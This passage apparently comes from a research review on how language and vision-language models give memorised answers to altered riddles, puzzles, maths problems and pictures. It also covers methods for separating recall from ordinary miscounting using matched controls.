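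Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to a matched control. They made trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles, then rewrote 64 of these with a new setting but the same logic. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

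The control replaces the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. It still reads like a brain-teaser, but this version isn't well known. Every model did better on the controls than on the trivial versions in the original setting, though models should have done equally badly on both if the habits of the genre were the only cause of the errors. This is good evidence that memory of the specific puzzle contributes to the errors, although a new setting can also make a question easier to follow.

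Results from the smaller models in the riddle experiment also suggest that memorisation can hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98% of the real riddles right but only 35% of the literal questions. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 75% of the real riddles and 57% of the literal questions. Opus continued 43% of the riddles almost word for word, compared with 10% for Haiku. If the literal questions were simply hard, one would expect the stronger model to do better on both kinds.

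Weaker models had no such advantage on RoR-Bench. Models that scored higher on the original problems also tended to do better on the altered ones, with a correlation of about 0.72. Many of the altered problems require a calculation or a plan, so a model needs some skill even after it has noticed the change. By contrast, a model needs almost no skill to recognise that a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday.

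A general habit of answering riddle-like questions inventively probably contributes to the errors too. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 continued only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but gave inventive answers to an estimated 42% of the literal questions. It may have memorised more of the answers than this suggests, since it closely paraphrased many of the riddles and a model can memorise a solution without the exact wording. Even so, memorised answers to the 30 riddles are unlikely to fully explain the inventive answers.

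### The Einstellung effect

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the Einstellung effect, to which cpldcpu compared the models' mistakes, in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one of them, jars $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure 100. The solution is to fill $B$, pour off enough to fill $A$ once and then enough to fill $C$ twice:

$$B-A-2C=127-21-6=100$$

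Luchins gave people several problems with the same solution, then asked them to measure 20 units using jars of 23, 49 and 3 units. The practised method still works, because $49-23-6=20$, but $23-3$ gives the answer in one step. Many people used the long method anyway. Luchins also tried jars of 28, 76 and 3 units with a target of 25. Here the practised method gives 42, and only the short one works.

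In most altered riddles, as in this last problem, the familiar solution is wrong. But an item in RoR-Bench is more like the problem before it. Four people need 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river, and they have one swimming ring, which at most two can use at a time. In the original, everyone crosses with the ring and someone has to keep bringing it back, so the best plan takes 17 minutes. In the altered version, only people who can't swim need the ring, and the first three can swim, so all four can cross at once in ten minutes.

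When Yan and colleagues gave o1 an English translation of this item, its plan still included carrying the ring back. They treat this as a failure, but the question is only how everyone can cross within 17 minutes, and the old plan still achieves that. Like the people with the water jars, o1 used a method that worked but was longer than necessary. If other items have the same flaw, some of the answers counted as errors on RoR-Bench are valid.

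The comparison with people is limited because Luchins's participants had learned their method a few minutes earlier, whereas models learn theirs in training. The closest equivalent for a model would be to show it the original problem with its solution immediately before the altered one. If this worked like Luchins's practice problems, the model should do worse, but Yan and colleagues found that most models did slightly better. Perhaps the difference is easier to notice when the two problems appear together.

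*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) also looked for the effect with examples in the prompt, using two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o on mathematical problems. The examples improved accuracy but didn't change the number of steps in the solutions. The models used more than one step on simple problems, which the paper interprets as a sign of a fixed habit. This is weak evidence, because a model may take extra steps to avoid mistakes.

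Researchers can also study the effect by teaching a model a rule and then changing it. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a participant works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. People usually get 70% to 80% of the cards right, and all the models did much worse. But the models didn't improve when a rule stayed the same for longer, so they may never have learned it properly. If so, their errors after a change don't show that they were still following the old rule. The study used open models, mostly from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how current commercial systems would perform.

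The people in the riddle experiment may also have had a fixed habit. Most everyday questions have literal answers, and people carried this expectation over to real riddles. Models were trained on huge numbers of riddles with their solutions, so they respond to riddles differently. Each group did well on the questions that suited its habit.

Only 8 of the 600 answers came from people who recognised the riddle, and the researchers excluded those, so the results don't show that people are better than models at resisting a remembered answer. A fairer comparison would give the literal questions to people who know the originals by heart. Some of them would probably answer "the horse is called Sunday" before noticing the word "Monday".

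### Reasoning models on altered puzzles

Results conflict on whether reasoning models are better at noticing a changed condition as they work through a problem. In Phantom Recall, o3 beat GPT-4o by 30 points. On RoR-Bench, reasoning models did better on the original problems but had little or no advantage on the altered ones.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues paired a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each of three companies:

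| Pair ("thinking" model first) | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 |

In the first pair, o3 is clearly better than GPT-4o at these puzzles, but it is a different model, released almost a year later, and any of the changes OpenAI made in that time could have helped. The other two gaps are much smaller, at 10 and 8 points. If the two Claude models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 37 to 25 would still occur about one time in six. The prompt also included an instruction to write out reasoning before answering, so even the "non-thinking" models did some.

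RoR-Bench allows a cleaner comparison, because Yan and colleagues ran two of their models with and without extended reasoning. The last column below gives the score on the 126 altered problems that have a solution. It is calculated as $(158a-32n)/126$, where $a$ is the model's score on all 158 altered problems and $n$ is its score on the 32 unsolvable ones.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Originals | All altered problems | No solution | With a solution |
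|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80.0 | 25.1 | 2.5 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Off | 73.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | On | 81.9 | 23.8 | 4.4 | 28.7 |

Extended reasoning made both models worse at recognising unsolvable problems, perhaps because a model that keeps working is more likely to find something that looks like a solution. On the solvable altered problems, it raised Gemini's score by almost five points but did not improve Claude's. Including the unsolvable problems therefore made Gemini's improvement look smaller, but even a gain of almost five points is small compared with the 30-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

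The difference between the collections may explain some of the disagreement. Extra steps help when a model has to recalculate a familiar puzzle with new numbers, but less when it has already misread the problem. On the drifting boat puzzle, the summary of o1's reasoning shows that the model planned to work out the distance and then the time for the return trip, and did both correctly, but used the wrong speed from the start. If this explanation is right, reasoning should help most on altered items that the familiar method can still solve. Nobody seems to have sorted the items in either collection this way to check.

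Another possible reason is that o3 is newer than any model in the RoR-Bench experiment. But reasoning models of that generation still had the problem. Malek and colleagues tested o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and found that every model did better once the famous setting was removed.

The evidence for 2026 models is thinner. Fascendini and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without extended reasoning, so Opus's low score on the literal questions may be a poor guide to how it performs with it. They explicitly turned extended reasoning off only for Qwen3.5 and kept the default settings for the other models, so if a company's default included some hidden reasoning, the models weren't tested under equal conditions.

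None of these experiments covers the leading models of autumn 2026. The most useful next test would run one of those models on the same altered puzzles and matched controls, with extended reasoning on and off. If reasoning helped equally on both, that would mean it improves puzzle-solving in general. A larger gain on the altered puzzles would suggest that reasoning also helps the model detect when a memorised answer no longer fits.

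## Familiar pictures with one detail changed

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, make a similar error with pictures. A model may report that an animal has four legs when the picture clearly shows five. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get such pictures wrong and how often the wrong answer is the usual number.

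Tokenisation may help explain errors on the strawberry question, where the model has to infer letters from tokens, but it can't explain a wrong count of legs that are visible in a picture. A vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model receives along with the question. The encoder can lose detail, and the language model may be bad at counting, so ordinary miscounting is still possible.

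The usual number in these tests is mostly general knowledge rather than the answer to a benchmark meme. Few people ask online how many legs a puma has, but the training data contains many examples of four-legged pumas.

### Five-legged pumas and four-striped shoes

To make the animal pictures, Vo and colleagues had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers discarded unclear results, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also had image generators change the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by giving an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. They used code to alter flags, chess positions and game boards. The collection also includes optical illusions and patterned grids. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

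Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five got every question right on a set of 66 unaltered pictures, but they averaged only 17% on the main collection. That average includes some unaltered optical illusions, and excluding them lowers it to about 13%.

Vo and colleagues report the usual answer as a percentage of all replies. The last column below shows it as a share of the errors, calculated as $b/(100-a)$, where $a$ is the percentage of correct replies and $b$ is the percentage that give the usual answer.

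| Subject | Change | Correct | Usual answer | Usual answer's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2% | 94% | 96% |
| Logos | Stripes, circles or other features changed | 6% | 93% | 99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% | 98% |
| Chess pieces, Western and Chinese | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% | 92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% | 96% |
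| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% | 56% |

These were also confident errors. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each question five times, the most common answer made up 93% of the replies on average. The models rated their own confidence at 91%, but they were right only 18% of the time.

The optical illusions are closer to famous riddles, because they come with a stock question and answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look different because of the circles around them. In the altered version, the two circles really do differ in size. GPT-4.1 was right about 92% of the original illusions but only 5% of the altered ones, which is consistent with recalling the stock answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered illusions (66%) than on the originals (43%), so it can't simply have been repeating those answers.

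### A missed leg or a remembered number

The 96% for animals is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. Every altered animal has one extra leg, so a model that counts the legs but misses one also gets the usual number. A leg is easy to miss because legs often overlap in a side view, and bird legs are thin.

Removing a part from a picture helps separate the two explanations, because a model that overlooks parts should report too few, while one that gives the usual number will report too many. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) compared removals with additions using 554 pairs of pictures, each a normal image and a copy with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when parts had been removed, which overlooking can't explain, and 22% to 36% of the time when parts had been added.

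The researchers checked that the edited area was fully visible, but a model might still treat the missing leg as hidden behind the others, which would be a reasonable guess about a real photograph. People rarely did this. A majority vote among 25 people was right on 97.5% of the altered pictures, though an individual would probably do somewhat worse.

On the altered pictures, the models' accuracy also fell as the number of parts increased, from 69% with two parts to 20% with seven or more. There was no such decline on the normal pictures. If the models had been counting the parts in those pictures, larger numbers should have been harder there too, so they were probably relying on what they knew about the subject. The decline on the altered pictures suggests that poor counting adds to the errors when that knowledge no longer helps.

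Across all 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number. Each question had four options, so a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would pick the usual number only a third of the time.

Vo and colleagues' patterned grids have no usual answer for a model to remember, because the researchers invented the patterns. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell follows the pattern, except in one cell. The models still got only 22% right, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. A model can therefore report what it expects instead of what the picture shows, even when the expectation comes from the rest of the picture rather than from training.

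### Warnings and missing backgrounds

Telling the models to be careful made little difference. In Vo and colleagues' tests, asking them to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised average accuracy by about two points, and asking them to double-check raised it by about three. On the animal pictures, telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%.

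When Alzahrani and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that some pictures had been altered and that counts might be unrealistic, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted also added 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject contributes to the error.

Vo and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing the background or other familiar context. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the usual answer fell from 76% to 35% of replies. But other wrong answers also rose, from 7% to 27%, so correct answers accounted for only about half of the drop in the usual answer. Familiar context makes models more likely to give the usual number, but many still miscount without it.

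When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, average accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no change when they replaced a name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal". The picture alone seems enough to make a model give the usual number, at least when the subject is easy to recognise.

The clearest sign of poor counting comes from o4-mini. Vo and colleagues showed it two labelled examples, one animal with four legs and one with five, and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of replies with the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8%, and the remaining 79% of replies gave some other wrong number. The model seems to have been unable to count the legs even when it stopped giving the usual number. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose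 from 10% to 61%, so it had evidently already been able to count many of the legs.

### Whether the models can see the extra leg

Vo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. A classifier using the vision encoder's output was right 95% of the time, and one using the language model's last layer was right 89% of the time. The model itself was right half the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. Datta and colleagues similarly found that language models can represent a correct letter count and still output a wrong one.

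There are two reasons for caution. An image generator had added the fifth leg in a separate editing step, so the classifiers may have detected traces of the editing rather than the leg itself. The model could also tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, even though rectangles have no usual number, while a classifier trained on its encoder's output was right 99% of the time. At least part of the model's problem is therefore a general weakness at counting.

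In October, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea differently in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before asking about an animal, they put worked examples of other animals in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct counts. Examples don't change a model's parameters, so if they correct the error, the model probably already had the necessary ability. Both the normal and the altered pictures came from an image generator, so traces of generation were less likely to reveal which ones were altered.

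With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones, averaged over questions about number, colour, shape, direction and position. If the examples had only taught it the answer format, it should have improved about equally on both, unless it had little room to improve on normal pictures.

On leg counting alone, the same model gained 29.4 points on altered pictures but lost 6.3 on normal ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to unreliable counting. The examples, about half of which were altered, may instead have biased the model toward unusual numbers. If so, some of the gain came from that bias and not from greater reliance on the picture.

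Results from models trained to point at objects show that the legs can be counted. Moondream-2B, a very small model, returns the coordinates of every object it finds, and Vo and colleagues used the number of coordinates as its answer. Moondream got 74% of the altered animals right, compared with 0.2% for o4-mini. Another pointing model, Molmo-72B, got 90% right on the animal questions where it pointed. These results are encouraging evidence for such training, but they don't isolate its effect because the models differ in many other ways. Moondream got only 17% of the logos and none of the grids right.

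### Newer models

GPT-5 averaged 31% in Vo and colleagues' tests, which was better than any of the original five models. Most of the improvement came from chess pieces, where it scored 85%. It was right less than 5% of the time on animals. Grok-4 averaged 18%.

*CounterCount* tested 16 models, including some from 2026. On average, they got 91.6% of the normal pictures right and 49.5% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. The gap was still large, but we can't tell from these results how much models have improved since 2025, because *CounterCount* uses different pictures, multiple-choice questions and sometimes larger changes than a single extra leg.

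Alzahrani and colleagues normally turned reasoning off, so the scores may understate how well the models do in everyday use. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, far too little to close the gap.

The evidence is also mixed on whether larger models are more prone to the error. Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Pixtral models gave the usual answer 72% of the time and the smaller one 59%, and that the larger of two Qwen models also gave it more often. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models gave the usual number less often in most of the model families they tested, with Gemma 3 the exception. Size could affect the error either way, because a larger model may know more about familiar subjects but also be better at counting.

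One more recent score suggests much more progress. In October 2026, AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on a test called Vlmsarebiased, which is also the name of Vo and colleagues' project website. If this is their test, run under similar conditions, the model has closed most of the gap on their images. But this score is weak evidence of a general improvement. The images are public, so the model may have been trained on them, which could have raised its score. Access to image tools could also have raised it.

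## How to tell a recalled answer from an ordinary mistake

When a model reports that a five-legged puma has four legs, it may be recalling the usual number or it may have missed a leg. Wrong answers to letter-counting questions and riddles raise similar doubts. One wrong answer rarely shows which kind of error occurred, but asking two well-chosen questions many times each can give a much clearer indication.

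### Choosing the altered item

The correct answer to the altered item must differ from the memorised answer. Otherwise a model that recalls the answer looks the same as one that works it out, and a wrong reply can't be the memorised answer. "Cranberry" has three r's, as "strawberry" does, so ChatGPT's miscount of the r's in "cranberry" is not evidence of recall.

| Question | Correct answer | Memorised answer | Can it reveal recall? |
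|---|---|---|---|
| r's in "strawberry" | 3 | 3 | No |
| r's in "cranberry" | 3 | 3 | No |
| b's in "blueberry" | 2 | 3 | Yes, but a miscount by one can also give 3 |
| e's in "strawberry" | 1 | 3 | Yes, and a miscount by one can't give 3 |
| r's in "strawberrry" | 4 | 3 | Yes, but a miscount by one or silent spelling correction can also give 3 |

Small miscounts are probably the most common, so a memorised answer is easier to tell from a miscount when it is far from the correct answer, as it is in the question about e's.

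Testers should also decide which answer counts as memorised before reading the replies. Web pages about "strawberry" contain both "two" and "three", so a tester who chose afterwards could treat either number as recall. Asking the model the original question first will usually show which answer to look for.

To test whether a model has memorised an item, researchers often use a different kind of change, rewording the item but keeping its answer the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with such a paraphrase. A model that memorised the item should do better on the original. This comparison can detect memorisation that produces right answers, but not recall errors, because the memorised answer is still correct for the paraphrase.

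### Measuring excess recall

Even on a suitable item, a model will sometimes give the memorised answer by accident. A matched control shows roughly how often. If $a$ is the memorised answer, the excess recall is

$$E=P(a\mid\text{altered item})-P(a\mid\text{matched control})$$

Suppose a model answers 3 for "strawberrry" in 60 of 100 runs and correctly answers 4 in the other 40. All run counts in this example are invented. The control is the made-up word "sprawmerrry", which also has eleven letters, with four r's in the same places. If the model answers 3 for that word in 15 of 100 runs, the excess recall is $0.60-0.15=0.45$, or 45 points.

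The control also removes some specific mistakes from the comparison. For instance, a model that counts only the last group of r's would answer 3 for both words, so this mistake would not add to the excess.

With 100 runs of each question, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{100}+\frac{0.15\times 0.85}{100}}\approx 0.061$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 45 ± 12 points, or 33 to 57. With only ten runs each, the margin would be nearly 40 points. Small effects are hard to detect even with 100 runs each. If both true rates were 50%, a difference of up to 14 points could easily arise by chance.

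The excess is not quite the share of runs in which the model recalled the answer. Assume that in a share $r$ of runs it recalls "three", and that in the rest it counts as well as it does on the control. Then

$$0.60=r+(1-r)\times 0.15,\qquad r=\frac{0.45}{0.85}\approx 0.53$$

The share is higher than the excess because in some of the runs with recall, the model would have answered 3 anyway.

The interval covers only chance variation between runs, and one made-up word may happen to be unusually easy, so using about ten control words is safer. If the model answers 3 between 5 and 25 times out of 100 for each of them, 60 stands out, but it wouldn't if the controls ranged from 5 to 70.

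Tokenisation can also distort the comparison. A made-up control word probably splits into different tokens from a misspelt "strawberry". Letters are harder to locate in longer tokens, so a control that splits into shorter ones may be easier, which would make the excess too large. For open models, testers can check the tokeniser and choose words that split in a similar way.

The tester should start a new conversation for each run, keep the wording and settings the same, and request the model by name so that a router can't substitute another.

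### Ruling out other explanations

An excess of 45 points would show that something about "strawberrry" makes the answer 3 more likely, but the model could still be silently correcting the spelling rather than recalling an answer. The made-up control word has no standard spelling to correct it to, although a model might shorten its ending to "merry".

One test is to ask a model how many r's are in "mulberrry", a misspelling that isn't the subject of any famous question. It has three r's, while the standard spelling has two, so a model that silently corrects the spelling should answer 2. Testing the same model on a made-up word such as "dulmerrry", with three r's in the same places, shows how often the model would answer 2 by miscounting.

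Suppose the model answers 2 for "mulberrry" in 40 of 100 runs and for "dulmerrry" in 10. Correcting the spelling then seems to account for about 30 points. If the model corrects "strawberrry" equally often, recall would account for the remaining 15 of the original 45 points. But this estimate depends on four measurements, each with sampling error, so its margin of error is about 16 points and the true value could be zero. Running each question 400 times would halve the margin. It is also doubtful that the model corrects both words equally often, since "strawberry" is much more common than "mulberry".

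Asking how many e's are in "strawberry" avoids the problem of spelling correction, but a model might mistakenly count the word's most frequent letter, r, and answer three without recalling the meme. "Successful" would be a good control because it also has ten letters, one e and another letter that occurs three times. If the model answers three much more often for "strawberry" than for "successful", counting the wrong letter can't easily explain the gap.

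A control for a riddle should keep the logic but change the famous setting, as Malek and colleagues did when they replaced the chameleons with football fans.

### Altered mathematics problems

To detect recall, researchers need to count memorised answers as well as measure the drop in accuracy. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to 279 competition problems so that the original method no longer worked and the answer was different. All 18 models did worse, with o1-mini falling from 94% to 78%. But for 15 of the 18, fewer than 10% of the errors matched the original answer, so most of the drop in those models can't be due to recalling it. The researchers had also deliberately made the problems harder, which may explain part of the drop.

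A model can also recall a method. After reading 20 errors, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation in this broader sense caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With so few errors, the 40% estimate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

In one original problem, ten people sit round a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The altered problem puts the presenters in order and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. This is 1/36, because the second presenter must be in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes gave the original problem's answer, 1/12, to the altered problem.

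The answer to the original problem is 1/12, but the model might have reached it by overlooking the order. A control with eleven people could help, because ignoring the order would then give 1/15, while the correct answer would be 1/45. If the model answered 1/15 just as often as it had answered 1/12, we wouldn't need memory of the original problem to explain the mistake.

In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems by stating the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. On six sets of these problems, models gave the original answer in 0.2% to 2.9% of replies. The rate was highest for a set based on problems from 2021 and lowest for one based on problems from 2026, as one would expect if models had memorised older problems. If the newest set serves as a rough control, the excess over it is at most 2.7 percentage points. Even this excess may not be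 recall, because the model could have copied the original answer from the reversed problem. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive.

A stronger design is to train the model oneself, so that there is no doubt about what it has seen. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained two models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They then changed one statement in each puzzle, keeping the difficulty similar but changing the solution. Their memorisation score is

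$$\frac{\text{puzzles solved}-\text{puzzles still solved after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. It was generally higher for puzzles from the models' training than for new ones, which served as matched controls. However, the score counts every wrong answer to a changed puzzle, even if the answer doesn't match the old solution. As the models memorised more puzzles, they also got better at solving new ones, so evidence of memorisation doesn't show that a model can't reason.

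*Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes between memorising a test item and answering differently because of it. The riddle results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrate this distinction. Excess recall measures whether a memorised item changes the answer, so a model with a low value may still have seen the original.

This method also needs only the model's replies. Other methods look for traces of memorisation in the probabilities a model gives to a test item. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried several of these on a deliberately contaminated Llama model. One, which compared each item with slightly altered copies, did no better than guessing, both before and after further training by reinforcement learning.

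### Why agreement between runs is no safeguard

A common way to improve a model's answers is to ask several times and take the most frequent reply. This works if the wrong answers vary, but a memorised answer tends to be the same each time, so voting can make the error more likely. In the invented example, a single run on "strawberrry" is right 40% of the time. A majority vote over 11 runs would be right about 25% of the time, and one over 101 runs only about 2%.

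*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models on most problems in a hard science benchmark. Althoubi (2026) reports in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for another.

Agreement can still be a useful signal for ordinary questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), agreement among five replies distinguished right from wrong answers better than any signal from a single reply. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak relationship between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark it tested. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often on the science questions, where its agreement was least informative.

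Agreement can also stay high when a change to the question makes a model fail. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to economics exam problems. Accuracy fell from 55% to 44%, while answer consistency stayed at about 0.86.

A repeated wrong answer isn't good evidence of recall either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors that were most common on questions about obscure subjects. In models trained further after initial text prediction, 68% of these errors were the same invented answer in every repeated run. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer without a famous question to recall it from. On multiple-choice questions, a bias toward options in a certain position can also make a model repeat a wrong answer.

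Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, even when the model's parameters don't change. He ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the answer $a$. If four of five wrong answers are "3", for example, $C=12/20=0.6$. $C$ rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the rise in $C$ isn't a reason to turn it off. But anyone measuring excess recall should use the same reasoning mode for the altered item and the control.

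### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal a recall error. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* tested a small model that runs on users' devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99% and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper measured this separation with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's stated confidence scored 0.53 on factual questions and 0.52 on arithmetic problems.

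Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked specifically at errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. They tested four models on trivia and science questions:

| Signal | Score on repeated errors | Score on varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between replies | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| The model's own judgement of its answer | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.85 |

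The result in the first row is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors for their lack of variation. The other two rows are more informative. Asking the model to judge its answer still helps somewhat, but all the signals are weaker on the errors that most resemble a memorised answer.

Comparing answers with another model may reveal such an error. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. This is less reassuring for benchmark memes, because different companies' models have probably learned the same famous answers from the web.

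High certainty in a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the right one. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9% to 43% of errors on questions that a model could answer correctly in other circumstances. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers that have a high probability and vary little in meaning between replies.

Stated confidence and token probability can also measure different things. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), stated confidence helped predict how a model would judge its own wrong answers when asked to verify them, with a score of 0.74. Token probabilities scored 0.48. Althoubi found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a high token probability indicated a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. He also tried giving confident replies more weight in a vote, but none of 280 combinations of method, model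 and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

These studies mostly used ordinary questions rather than altered versions of famous ones. The altered pictures are a more direct test, and the models were highly confident about them and usually wrong. A high confidence score therefore doesn't rule out recall, though a low one may be a useful warning.

### The earlier cases compared

The table rates how well each case supports recall over its main rival. A rating doesn't indicate how often the error happens.

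| Case | Evidence for recall | Main rival explanation | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three r's in "strawberrry" | Weak | Spelling correction or miscounting | "Sprawmerrry" and "mulberrry" |
| Three b's in "blueberry" | Weak to moderate | Miscounting | "Bluebird" |
| Three e's in "strawberry" | Weak to moderate | Miscounting, or counting the r's | "Successful" |
| One or two r's in "cranberry" | None for "three" | Miscounting | None can help, because "three" is correct |
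| Walking to the car wash | None | A rule about short distances | None, since the coffee shop serves as one |
| The male surgeon is the mother | Strong | Treating the question as a misprint | The plumber question, asked repeatedly |
| Seven river crossings for a picnic | Strong | Treating any such story as a puzzle | A picnic with other animals and food |
| Overriding parents who had consented | Fairly strong | A general link between religion and refusal | A less familiar treatment |
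| Phantom Recall | Weak to moderate | Difficult or unclear questions | Unfamiliar puzzles of the same form |
| RoR-Bench | Moderate | Using a familiar method | Unfamiliar problems of the same form |
| Literal versions of riddles | Moderate | A habit of looking for tricks | New questions in the same style |
| Trivial versions of known puzzles | Fairly strong | The new setting is easier to follow | A check that both settings are equally clear |
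| Altered pictures | Strong for the usual number | Poor counting | Invented subjects with as many parts |

The surgeon case ranks high, even though it comes from a single conversation, because answering "the mother" is a much more specific mistake than miscounting letters.

Some of the larger studies could provide better evidence if someone re-examined the replies. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their altered puzzles as closed questions. One asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The memorised answer is "frozen", and it would be easy to count how often a model chooses it. A model guessing at random would choose it half the time, so even these questions need a control.

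Vo and colleagues came closest to measuring excess recall when they removed the background and other familiar context from their pictures. The share of replies with the usual number fell by 41 percentage points. This drop could understate excess recall, because the subject was often still recognisable, or overstate it, because the parts may have been easier to count without a background.

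## What reduces answers from memory

The right remedy depends on what caused the error. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberrry" because it can't use the letters needs better access to them, but that wouldn't help a model that calls a boy's father his mother. Few studies of remedies separate the causes. Most report only whether accuracy improved, which doesn't show that the model answered from memory less often.

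### Prompts that forbid assumptions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to prevent recall by forbidding it. With their prompt, a model had to read each puzzle twice, list the given facts, solve the puzzle in steps and check the result against the question. The prompt also banned memorised solutions, unstated assumptions and "standard" interpretations. If something was missing, the model could reply that it couldn't solve the puzzle. They tested the prompt on five open models, using their 149 altered puzzles:

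| Model | Usual prompt | Prohibitive prompt | Gain in points | Net gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% | 10.1 | 15 |
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% | 6.7 | 10 |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% | 6.1 | 9 |
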